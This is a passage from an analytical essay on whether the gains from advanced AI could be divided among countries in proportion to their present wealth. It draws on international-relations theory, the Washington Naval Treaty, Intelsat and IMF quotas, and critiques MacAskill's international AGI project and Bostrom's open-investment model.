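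A would lose more if the gains were divided equally per head. With thousandfold growth, A's 60 units would become about 10,050, and the utility of each inhabitant would rise by 5.1, compared with 6.9 under the proportional rule. Each inhabitant of C, which has six times as many people as A, would be 1.8 better off than under the proportional rule. A might well resist an equal division, but it would still be 168 times as rich as today.

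A strong wish to keep their present position relative to others would explain why powerful states and owners would settle on the proportional rule. Abundance alone cannot explain it, because they could accept many other divisions if extra shares matter little to them, and may hold out for more if extra shares matter a lot.

### Rank and relative gains

If the powerful care only about how countries rank, many rules will satisfy them. Giving each country an equal amount, for example, would still leave A ahead of B and B ahead of C. The powerful need the proportional rule only if they want to preserve the ratios between holdings. States have sometimes bargained over ratios, as the naval powers did over battleships in the 1920s.

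Scholars of international relations have long argued about how much states care about others' gains as well as their own. A state that cares only about its own gains seeks absolute gains, and one that also cares about how much others get seeks relative gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist view that fear of others' relative gains limits cooperation. No higher authority protects states, so each has to worry that a partner will use a larger gain against it. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that some may want the top rank but all fear that others will rise. He even claimed that a state will forgo large absolute gains if it expects its partners to gain more (quoted in Lieshout, 1992, *Neo-institutional realism*).

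On this view, states seek gains that preserve the existing balance of capabilities. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, quotes a related claim from Grieco's later book that international arrangements may collapse when they fail to produce "a balanced sharing among partners" of gains and costs. If balanced sharing keeps capabilities in the same ratio, and wealth tracks capabilities, the proportional rule is balanced by definition. This is the best support for the claim that states concerned about rank would accept the rule.

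Grieco's formula for a state's interests leads to a different result. If a state receives V and its partner receives W, the state's utility is

V − k(W − V),

where *k* measures how sensitive it is to gaps in its favour or against it. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies. The formula counts the gap in units and ignores what the two states had before. Under the proportional rule A receives 540 units and C receives 90, a gap of 450. If *k* is above 0.2, C's utility is negative and C should refuse, although the ratio between the two has not changed. A, meanwhile, likes the rule even more than its 540 units would suggest.

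The two versions of the theory differ in the same way as relative and absolute inequality. Which one fits depends on how states turn wealth into strength. If the outcome of a war depends on the ratio of forces, a proportional division leaves C no more exposed than before. But if conquering C takes a lead of some fixed size, C may have been safe with a gap of 50 units and may not be safe with a gap of 500. In a well-known remark that Grieco cites, the realist Kenneth Waltz warned that if two states divide a gain two to one, the first may use its "disproportionate gain" to damage or destroy the other. This remark does not settle which version fits, because a two-to-one division is disproportionate between equals but proportional between states that already stand at two to one.

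Grieco's historical cases show that such worries can affect agreements. Studies he cites suggest that a European plan for monetary union broke down in the 1970s because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much. Special subsidies later helped draw Italy and Ireland into its successor, the European Monetary System. Norway became interested in a proposed Nordic economic arrangement partly because Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. These cases support Grieco's claim that states care about who gains more. But the worried parties were worried about a country with a stronger economy, and the remedy was to give them more, so a promise to keep everyone's share constant might not have reassured them.

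Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned whether states have a fixed preference for relative gains. He used a simple game-theoretic model to trace their concern with relative gains to the constraints they face. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, summarises Powell's later view that the strength of this concern is an outcome to be explained, for instance by whether attack is easier than defence. Miller thinks the original debate was misguided because the two sides assumed different preferences but used much the same model, so evidence of how states behave could not settle it.

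If Powell is right, technology could change how much the powerful care about ratios. Drexler believes defences could become strong enough that one party's resources would not threaten another's security, though his essay leaves the argument for this to later work. Powerful states would then have less reason to insist on a proportional share. If AI instead made surprise attacks easier, even a proportional division might not reassure them, because any growth in a rival's forces could be dangerous.

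Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Suppose, for example, that every state holds 10 units, and a deal between two of them gives the first 2 more and the second 3 more. If there are no other states, the first state's share of the total falls from 50 per cent to 48. If there are eight others, its share rises from 10 per cent to 11.4, because it has moved ahead of all eight.

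In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that his main result did not depend on the disputed assumptions. He had already accepted that relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

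AI is close to that case, since the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Each may care a great deal about its share relative to the other's, and much less about whether Kenya or Peru doubles its share. Lieshout similarly argues that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in what they gain. Concern about rank therefore gives the strongest rivals a reason to preserve the ratio between them, but only a weak reason to hold every poor country to its present share.

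### What each party expects without an agreement

Lieshout objected mainly that Grieco ignored what a state would have if it stayed out of a deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance, and still join if the alliance saves it from destruction. It may also reject a deal that favours it over its partner if it would do better on its own.

A makes the same comparison when deciding whether to accept the proportional rule. It has 60 units now and would end with 600 under the rule. It accepts if it expects 500 without an agreement, but refuses if it expects 800, even though 600 is ten times what it has now and its rank would not change. A's present wealth affects the comparison only through what A could achieve alone.

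Uncertainty makes A easier to satisfy. Suppose that going alone gives it a 70 per cent chance of 800 units and a 30 per cent chance of staying at 60 after a conflict. Its expected payoff is 578 units, so it would prefer a guaranteed 600. If its utility is logarithmic, it would accept any guaranteed amount above about 368. The need for A's consent would therefore justify offering only about 368 units, rather than 600.

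The argument gives even less support to C's proportional share. If C expects 15 units without an agreement, the others do not need to give it 100 to get its consent, and if C cannot block the agreement, they could sign without it. Defending C's share therefore requires another reason, such as fairness. But a small economy that controls something the others need can demand more than its proportional share. Taiwan might be able to do this because of its hold on chip packaging.

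Powell (1996) reached a related conclusion about war. In his model, the probability of war depends on the gap between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. When the gap is small, a state would lose more by fighting than it would gain. By the same reasoning, a division of AI gains by present wealth should be fairly secure if power is distributed like wealth. It becomes less secure if AI shifts power to some countries and the shares do not change to match.

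A state that expects to rise has its own reason to refuse the rule. Miller discusses a 1993 agreement in which India and China reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border, which China had largely imposed after a war in 1962. He counts this as a relative loss for India, because India wanted more than it had. A government that expects its country to catch up could see the proportional rule as a similar loss. If most future wealth came from AI, a share fixed at today's level would largely stop India from catching up with the United States.

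The United States is a harder case because its share of AI computing power is much larger than its share of world output. Suppose that world output grows from 100 to 1,000 and that GDP at market prices sets the shares. Under the rule, the United States would go from 25.7 to 257. If it expected to capture half of the gains without an agreement, it would reach about 476, so it would refuse. It would accept only if it expected to capture no more than about 26 per cent of the gains alone, or if going alone were risky enough. If success meant reaching 476 and failure meant staying at 25.7, the chance of failure would have to be at least 49 per cent for a government that cares about expected output, or 21 per cent for one with logarithmic utility.

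The United States has three quarters of the world's AI computing power, but it would not necessarily get three quarters of the gains. Foreign customers benefit from cheap AI, foreign shareholders own part of the American companies, and Chinese models compete with American ones. These factors reduce what the United States could keep, but there is no reason to think they would reduce it to exactly the American share of GDP.

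Large parties other than the United States would find GDP shares easier to accept. China would get about the same whether shares were based on GDP or computing power, and India would do better under GDP. A GDP rule would thus suit most countries but might lose the United States, whose refusal would matter most. The United States would prefer a rule based on computing power, but India would then accept only if it expected even less without an agreement.

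Even if a government accepts the rule, the owners under its authority may not. Milner criticised research on international cooperation for neglecting domestic politics, and the same criticism applies here. If the United States agreed to GDP shares and taxed its technology companies to pay for them, the companies' owners could end up with less than they would have had without the agreement. Drexler's billionaires would still be the richest people, but some of them might have expected to own more. Owners cannot block a treaty as a rival state can, but they can lobby legislators or move assets abroad.

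Finally, a party will not give up much today for an agreement it expects others to break. Political scientists often model this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. In Miller's version, players who cheat each other three times lose 15 points each, while players who cooperate three times lose 3, so the prospect of later rounds can give them a reason to cooperate. But Miller points out that if one player can eliminate the other, there may be no later round and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A country that expected AI to make it invulnerable would have little to fear from keeping all the gains once they arrived. Rivals that foresaw this might try to obstruct its AI development now, even if it had promised them a proportional share.

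## Three past agreements that divided shares by existing strength

States have previously agreed to shares based on their existing strength. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 based shares on military capability, the satellite organisation Intelsat based them on telephone traffic, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) bases them on economic weight. The history of each agreement helps to show what set the shares, why the strongest state accepted them, how weaker states responded, and whether the shares changed when strength did.

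### Battleships and the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning expensive new battleships. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, his plan called for banning the construction of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, scrapping those already being built, and fixing the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. Hughes based the ratio on the navies' existing strength, which avoided an argument about how large a navy each country needed. He offered to scrap 30 American ships, half of them unfinished.

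The delegations then disagreed about how to measure existing strength. The Americans gave each navy partial credit for ships under construction, which put Japan at about 60 per cent of the American level. The Japanese left out unfinished ships and arrived at about 70 per cent. They also objected that Hughes had listed the battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, although Japan had commissioned it three weeks before the conference. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in exchange the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

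Japan wanted a fleet 70 per cent as strong as the American one because its planners believed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the fleet defending Japan. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as a Japanese fleet at 70 per cent, and 1.67 times as strong as one at 60 per cent. The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference* gives as 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. A share of 70 per cent would have allowed Japan only another 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

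Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Without strong bases in Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan, so the limits partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes agreed because he believed Congress would not pay for such bases in peacetime anyway. The article concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. Hughes also had the advantage that American codebreakers had read instructions from Tokyo allowing the Japanese delegation to settle for 60 per cent if necessary.

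The United States could probably have outbuilt both rivals, but its voters did not want to pay for it. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed adding more than 50 first-line vessels, which would have made the American fleet larger than the British. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the period, voters rejected Wilson's agenda, and his successor, Warren Harding, saw political advantage in limiting arms. Without an agreement, the size of the American fleet would therefore have depended on what Congress would fund as well as what American shipyards could build. The head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, feared that in an unrestricted race Japan would fall well below 60 per cent.

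The treaty had no procedure for adjusting the ratio as the countries' strength changed. It also set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the navies kept competing in those. A 1930 treaty signed in London extended limits to these ships. It gave Japan equality in submarines and about 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese naval officers considered this humiliating, and Japan began to demand equality in all types of ship. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and was free of the limits when the treaty expired at the end of that year.

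The American economy was still several times as large as Japan's. In 1941, Japanese planners projected that their fleet, then at about 70 per cent of the American level, would fall to 30 per cent by 1944 because of new American construction. A ratio based on shipbuilding capacity would have given Japan less than its agreed 60 per cent. Japan's leaders had become less willing to tolerate inferiority, so regular updates to match actual strength would not have satisfied them.

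The treaty limited arms. All the signatories saved money, but none had to give any of it to another. The treaty is therefore evidence about whether strong states will accept ratios, but it provides very little evidence about whether they will share wealth.

### Telephone traffic and Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. Its members put in capital and paid for the satellite service they used, and they received access to the technology and a return on their investment. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, tells this history and presents Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI.

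Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States, the largest user, began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. The count also included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls between the mainland and Hawaii, Guam or Puerto Rico raised the American share. As new members joined, the founders' shares shrank in proportion. But newcomers together could hold no more than 17 per cent, and the agreements guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent.

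The United States therefore had a permanent veto, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of its own majority. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

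The American government could have built the satellite system alone. It had a large technological lead, and COMSAT, the company it had set up for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. But the government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a monopoly that served only rich countries. A jointly owned system suited these aims better than an American one. Other countries also had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, so the United States needed some consent anyway.

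European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc instead. The main concession they won from the United States was a promise to replace the 1964 agreements, which were explicitly temporary, with permanent ones. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a weak position for a few years and expect a better one later. The United States wanted control of the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and cared less about what came later.

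The developing countries had no such leverage because they took no part in the talks. The United States had decided early to exclude them and the United Nations, since it expected them to ask for one vote per country. Many joined later on terms the founders had settled. The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

The United States kept its promise. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973. They continued to base votes on use but capped the American vote at 40 per cent. They also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, added an assembly in which each country had one vote, and created a procedure for members to set up separate regional systems, which the earlier agreements had ruled out.

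The promise may have held partly because the United States could not decide the outcome alone. At the final conference, changes to unresolved parts of the text needed a two-thirds majority, and the 1964 agreements had already required that all parties be able to help determine policy. American negotiators had also expected from the start that their country would lose its dominant position. The promise would have faced a harder test if the American lead had grown in the meantime, as a country's lead in AI might. Forethought also notes that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects its dominance to increase.

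Intelsat lasted until 2001, when its members privatised it for reasons other than a dispute over shares. By then, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to win over other countries by offering them satellite service.

Unlike the naval treaty, Intelsat distributed something of value, but its members had to invest to receive a return. A proportional rule for AI could give a country a share of the gains because it was rich, even if it had paid for none of the AI. Intelsat's history offers some support for tying control to use and returns to investment, but much less for giving countries a share because they are rich.

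### Economic weight and the International Monetary Fund

The IMF lends to countries that have trouble paying for imports or repaying foreign debts. Each member has a quota that determines how much it must contribute, guides how much it can borrow, and sets its share of any new reserve assets the IMF creates (IMF, 2026). The quota also determines most of the member's votes.

Since 2008 the IMF has used a formula to calculate what share of quotas each member should have. The share is proportional to

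(0.5Y + 0.3O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95,

where every variable is the country's percentage of the world total. Y is GDP, with a weight of 60 per cent on the figure at market exchange rates and 40 per cent on the figure at purchasing power parity. O is openness, which measures payments to and from other countries. V is variability, which measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and R is its official reserves. The exponent narrows the differences slightly, so a country whose weighted total is ten times another's gets a calculated share only 8.9 times as large.

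Political bargaining has influenced IMF quotas from the start, although the formula looks like a neutral measurement. The economist Raymond Mikesell, who drafted the first formula for the US Treasury in 1943, later recalled that his superior had told him roughly which quotas it should produce. The United States was to get about $2.9 billion and Britain about half of that, with the Soviet Union and China next. Mikesell then looked for weights that gave this result.

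The present formula does not set quotas automatically either. China has 6.40 per cent of quotas, slightly less than Japan, whose economy is less than a quarter as large at market prices. Boston University researchers calculated that if members redistributed all quotas strictly by the formula, China's share of the votes would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 per cent and the American share would fall from about 16.5 to 13.99 per cent.

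Those few points matter because the most important decisions, including changes to quotas, need 85 per cent of the votes. Only the United States has more than 15 per cent, so it is the only member that can block these decisions on its own, including a change that would end its veto.

Poor countries have a little more voting power in the IMF than their quotas imply. Ethiopia has 0.06 per cent of quotas and 0.09 per cent of votes, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. It has 3,007 votes for its quota, plus the 1,452 basic votes that every member receives. Quotas also do not strictly limit loans. Ethiopia's current IMF loan programme, worth about $3.4 billion, is eight and a half times its quota.

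#### The 2021 allocation

In August 2021 the IMF created $650 billion worth of special drawing rights (SDRs), which governments can exchange for dollars, euros and other major currencies. It divided them among its members in proportion to their quotas. This decision resembles a proportional division of AI gains more closely than any other made under the three agreements, because the assets were new and members did not have to pay for them.

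The United States received about $113 billion, while low-income countries together received about $21 billion, or 3 per cent of the total. Low-income countries have roughly a fifth of the world's people, so a division by population would have given them around $130 billion. The allocation came to about $340 per person in the United States and a little over $3 per person in Ethiopia. A small share could still be valuable to a poor country. Liberia, whose quota is large for its economy, received the equivalent of about a tenth of its annual output.

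The United States, the strongest member, had objected to this kind of division a year earlier. In April 2020 its Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, opposed a new allocation partly because about 70 per cent would go to the G20, a group of large economies, most of which did not need it, and only 3 per cent to the poorest countries. The next administration supported an allocation on the same terms. It did not need approval from Congress, because US law requires a vote only for larger allocations, and $650 billion was just under the limit.

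The G20 then called for richer members to lend poorer countries $100 billion from their own allocations. The loans were voluntary and did not increase the poorer countries' quotas. The IMF's Resilience and Sustainability Trust is one of the funds that pass them on. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, cited financing through this trust as an example of lower-value work that the IMF should reduce. Poorer countries could rely on the shares their quotas gave them, but anything beyond those shares depended on the continuing goodwill of richer governments.

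#### The 50 per cent increase and the delayed realignment

In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, which would raise the total from about 476 billion to 716 billion SDRs. This is the simplest form of the proportional rule, and it leaves China's share at 6.40 per cent.

Many developing countries also wanted their shares to grow. Caixin Global's *China Renews Calls for IMF Quota Reform* (2025) reports China's argument that emerging and developing economies have 40 per cent of the votes but produce 60 per cent of world GDP. The GDP figure is correct at purchasing power parity. At market exchange rates, these economies produce only about 40 per cent of world GDP, so as a group they are barely under-represented. China is under-represented by either measure, since its share of world GDP is at least two and a half times its share of quotas.

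Members could have used the increase to correct part of this without reducing anyone's existing quota. If they had allocated the increase according to the formula, China's share of the votes would have risen from 6.1 to roughly 8.7 per cent. The American share would have fallen from 16.5 to roughly 15.7 per cent, still enough for a veto. So the threat to the veto cannot by itself explain why members raised every quota by the same percentage, though the United States would have had little margin left for the next review.

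China consented to the increase anyway. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent of quotas had consented, but the United States had not, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The increase needs 85 per cent. Even if every other remaining member agreed, the total would reach only about 82.6 per cent, so the increase cannot take effect without the United States. The IMF has extended the deadline several times, most recently to 15 November 2026, according to its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In mid-October, the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress.

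Realignment, or changing members' shares to fit the present world economy, has moved even more slowly. The last one dates from 2010 and took effect in 2016, after the US Congress had delayed it for years. In 2023 the GlobalCapital editorial *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* warned that the IMF could lose its unique status as a lender of last resort if it handled the question badly. The G-24 (2025), a group of developing countries, noted that members had missed a June 2025 deadline for developing possible approaches.

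In April 2026 the members agreed on the principles that quotas should better reflect relative positions in the world economy, that the poorest members' shares should be protected, and that no member's share should change too much in any one review. They have also agreed to work on a new formula. Bessent said in October that any realignment should reflect relative position and a new formula, so the United States accepts the aim, at least in general terms.

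Who gains will depend on the formula. Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* describes one version that would raise the quota share of emerging and developing economies other than China from 32.04 to 36.2 per cent. Every version examined in the paper would raise China's share considerably. Ethiopia could also gain from a formula that the IMF is exploring, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026). As of October 2026, IMF members had not agreed on a formula or new shares.

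### Consent and durability

| | Washington Naval Treaty | Intelsat | IMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set the shares | Capital ships, finished and unfinished | Telephone traffic, later use of the satellites | Economic formula and bargaining |
| What the strongest state gained | An end to costly shipbuilding | Control of early decisions | A lasting veto |
| What weaker states gained besides their shares | Limits on American and British bases in the Pacific | Technology and a promise to renegotiate | Basic votes and access to loans |
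| Did the shares adjust? | Not for capital ships | Yes | Rarely |
| What happened | Japan withdrew and the treaty expired in 1936 | Members privatised it in 2001 | It still operates |

These cases cannot show that dividing shares by existing strength wins consent more often than other rules do. States reached agreement in all three, and I did not choose them at random from a longer list that included failures.

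The naval powers failed to agree on cruisers in Geneva in 1927, although they again started from ratios. States have also accepted different rules. The United States insisted on weighted votes in the IMF but accepted one vote per country in the United Nations General Assembly, whose resolutions mostly do not bind its members. The United States was also the strongest party, or one of the two strongest, in all three agreements, so they may be better evidence about American politics than about powerful states in general.

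Negotiators seem to have used existing strength mainly as a starting point for bargaining. At the naval conference, they argued over Hughes's ratio and then made it acceptable to Japan by adding the limits on fortifications. The Europeans accepted shares based on telephone traffic because the arrangement was temporary. Neither Japan nor the Europeans agreed simply because the shares matched present strength.

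The United States, the strongest state, also accepted less than it could have obtained alone. It agreed to naval equality with Britain and gave up control of a satellite system that it could have built by itself. This counts against the idea that a leading AI power would necessarily refuse any share smaller than it could capture. But in both cases the United States had other reasons to agree, such as opposition to naval spending among voters and competition for influence in the Cold War. A country leading in AI may not have reasons as strong.

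The evidence on durability is also mixed. Intelsat, whose shares adjusted, outlasted the naval treaty by more than twenty years. But the IMF has lasted longest of the three, even though its shares lag decades behind changes in the world economy. A dissatisfied IMF member has little to gain by leaving, because it would lose access to loans and gain no votes. Japan, by contrast, could leave the naval treaty and start building battleships.

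The procedure for revising shares also matters. Under Intelsat's temporary agreements, members had to renegotiate, and the strongest member could not dictate the result. In the IMF, the strongest member can block any revision. A proportional rule for AI gains that required the leading country's consent for every change could keep shares in place long after they stopped matching countries' wealth or power.

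The largest difference from sharing AI gains is that none of these agreements required the strongest state to give up a large part of its own income. The naval treaty saved it money, Intelsat paid it a return, and the 2021 allocation gave it $113 billion. If AI gains were divided by GDP, the United States might have to give up hundreds of billions of dollars a year that its companies could otherwise keep. Almost three years after the 2023 quota increase was agreed, Congress had still not approved it, even though it would require far less from the United States because the IMF would also borrow less from members.

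## Two current proposals for ownership of advanced AI

Two recent proposals would settle in advance who owns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful mental work, rather than take income from American companies after they have earned it. Owners would receive AGI's profits in proportion to their shares. The philosopher Will MacAskill would give the United States just over half of an international project to build AGI, with shares mostly following present power. Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, would let anyone who can pay buy shares in AGI companies, so ownership would follow present wealth. Neither proposal would divide all the gains from AI, because customers also benefit from cheap services and governments collect taxes.

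### MacAskill's international project

MacAskill set out his plan, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies, pay for much larger training runs than they would otherwise attempt, and forbid its members to train frontier models elsewhere without its approval. It would divide its equity as follows:

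| Owner | Share of equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its share |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their shares |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Pay nothing; half goes equally to each country, half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Buy in stages |

A country is in good standing if it does not train very large models without permission and does not attack members. A country in good standing would also get cheap access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other countries would get none of these benefits, and members would exclude them from AI-related trade.

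The 10 per cent is the only equity that countries would receive free. If about 195 countries qualified, India would get about 0.9 per cent of the project this way, although it has 3.6 per cent of world GDP at market prices. The 58 low-income economies together would get about 2.5 per cent, although they have 4.5 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity. Unless they bought more, India and the low-income economies would get less than if shares were proportional to GDP. The half divided equally among countries favours those with small populations. A country with a hundredth of the average population would get a hundred times as much from that half as from the half divided by population.

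The United States would have to pay for its 52 per cent. If all buyers paid at the same rate, it would supply $52 of every $90 raised, or about 58 per cent. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would make the American contribution about $580 billion. He concedes that governments might find it politically difficult to invest such sums.

### What the 52 per cent tracks

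MacAskill justifies the American majority on grounds of feasibility. The United States dominates economically and politically, especially in AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is American domination anyway. But 52 per cent doesn't match any common measure of the country's present wealth or power. It has about a quarter of world GDP at most, and about three quarters of AI computing power.

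The figure makes more sense as a voting threshold. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make those decisions alone. Intelsat's founders guaranteed the United States 50.5 per cent of the votes for a similar purpose. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as letting the United States run the project day to day while giving other countries real influence over a few decisions. This is meant to make the plan easier to accept and less bureaucratic.

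That reasoning supports giving the United States 52 per cent of the votes, but it does not show that it needs 52 per cent of the profits. A company can separate votes from profits by issuing shares with different voting rights, and a treaty could do the same. The United States might hold 52 per cent of the votes and 30 per cent of the profits. It would have less reason to invest on those terms, but that argument rests on how much it contributes rather than on its dominance.

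The choice of founders does not closely reflect countries' power either. New Zealand is a founder because it belongs to the Five Eyes. Taiwan is not a founder, despite its hold on chip packaging, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join later. China is not a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. Taiwan and China could both buy equity, and Taiwan might get a discount in return for providing chip factories.

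MacAskill calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". In a footnote to his Forethought note, he defends the American share as possibly the best feasible option, assuming that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. His defence depends mostly on the second assumption. Intelsat gives some reason to doubt it, because the United States later accepted a 40 per cent cap on its votes there. However, it did not then have the kind of growing lead that it may have in AI.

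### Voting power and safeguards

For major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI and when to deploy it, MacAskill wants a two-thirds majority of votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67 per cent of the equity, so if nearly all of them agreed, they could make any major decision without the support of the rest of the world.

The United States might come closer to deciding alone than the table suggests. Companies and individuals get no votes, and unsold equity carries none. If the project counted only the votes that countries held, the United States would have 52 of at most 77 votes, or at least 67.5 per cent, before any country bought part of the 23 per cent. It would then need other founders only because two-thirds of them must agree, a requirement that the draft treaty's voting article omits.

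A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the plan in Forethought's note a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes and could not see why other countries would agree to it. The commenter wrongly attributed to the Five Eyes the 67 per cent that all nine founders would hold together, but China and Brazil are little better off under the correct figure. MacAskill answers that countries outside the project would otherwise have even less control over AGI. That may well be enough to make them join, but it would also be enough if the American share were 60 per cent, so it does not show that 52 per cent is fair.

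The treaty would formally be temporary, since members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But amending the treaty is a major decision, so a country with 52 per cent of the votes could block any amendment. That country would also be negotiating after the project had built AGI, when it might need its partners least.

MacAskill recognises that the United States might seize the project's data centres, half of which would be in the country. He would therefore give every founder access to a kill switch and divide the encrypted model among them, so that unlocking it would require two-thirds of them. But he adds that the United States plausibly would not accept the kill switches. A weaker version would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned. The argument from feasibility therefore counts against the safeguards as well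 as against fairer shares, and without safeguards the other founders' 15 per cent would depend on American goodwill.

Forethought's note lists several reasons for the United States to join, including shared costs, foreign talent and first claim on scarce chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill admits that many of these threats are far from realistic today. He thinks they would become more plausible if governments expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, because countries would then fear losing all their power. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as merely comparable to electricity or the internet, in which case the shared costs would matter more.

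He has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people intend. Wiblin's (2026) interview summary, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, presents the project mainly as a safer alternative to one run by the United States alone, because any single democracy might become authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together. This is a good reason to spread control among countries, but it gives little guidance on how they should divide the profits.

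### Bostrom's open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model based on companies instead of governments. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy their shares. In the paper's main example, a single American company is listed on a stock exchange, and even rival countries could each buy perhaps up to 20 per cent of it. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it.

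Bostrom offers three reasons for the model. Countries already have laws and courts that protect shareholders, and he thinks these may prove more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a personal interest in protecting the company. He compares this to multinationals taking on prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with uncertain rule of law. He also thinks the model has a realistic chance because it resembles current ownership arrangements. Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public, and large investors from friendly countries can probably negotiate stakes in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

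The model comes close to the proportional rule only if everyone invests the same fraction of their wealth. A person who puts a fraction *f* of their wealth into shares that then grow by a factor *k* ends with

1 + *f*(*k* − 1)

times what they had, if nothing else changes. Suppose the shares grow tenfold. Someone who invested 20 per cent of their wealth would have 2.8 times as much as before, and someone who invested 2 per cent would have 1.18 times as much. A family that needs all its money for food and rent can't invest anything. Poor people would therefore tend to get less than a proportional share, unless a government or charity bought shares for them. Bostrom suggests that sovereign wealth funds, religious organisations and charities could do so.

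### Bostrom's comparison of Gini coefficients

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence under open investment, but asks what the alternative is. He mainly compares open investment with a project owned by the US government, which he argues would be less equal as measured by the Gini coefficient.

He puts the coefficient for world wealth at about 0.89. Standard databases do not include one for share ownership. He estimates it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, higher than for wealth because financial assets are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The richest 1 per cent of Americans, for example, own about 35 per cent of American wealth but 54 per cent of publicly traded shares.

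For the national project, Bostrom assumes that all Americans hold equal stakes and everyone else holds nothing. He calculates the coefficient from a Lorenz curve, which shows what share of the total the poorest part of the population holds. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, which gives

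B = ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, and G = 1 − 2B = 0.958,

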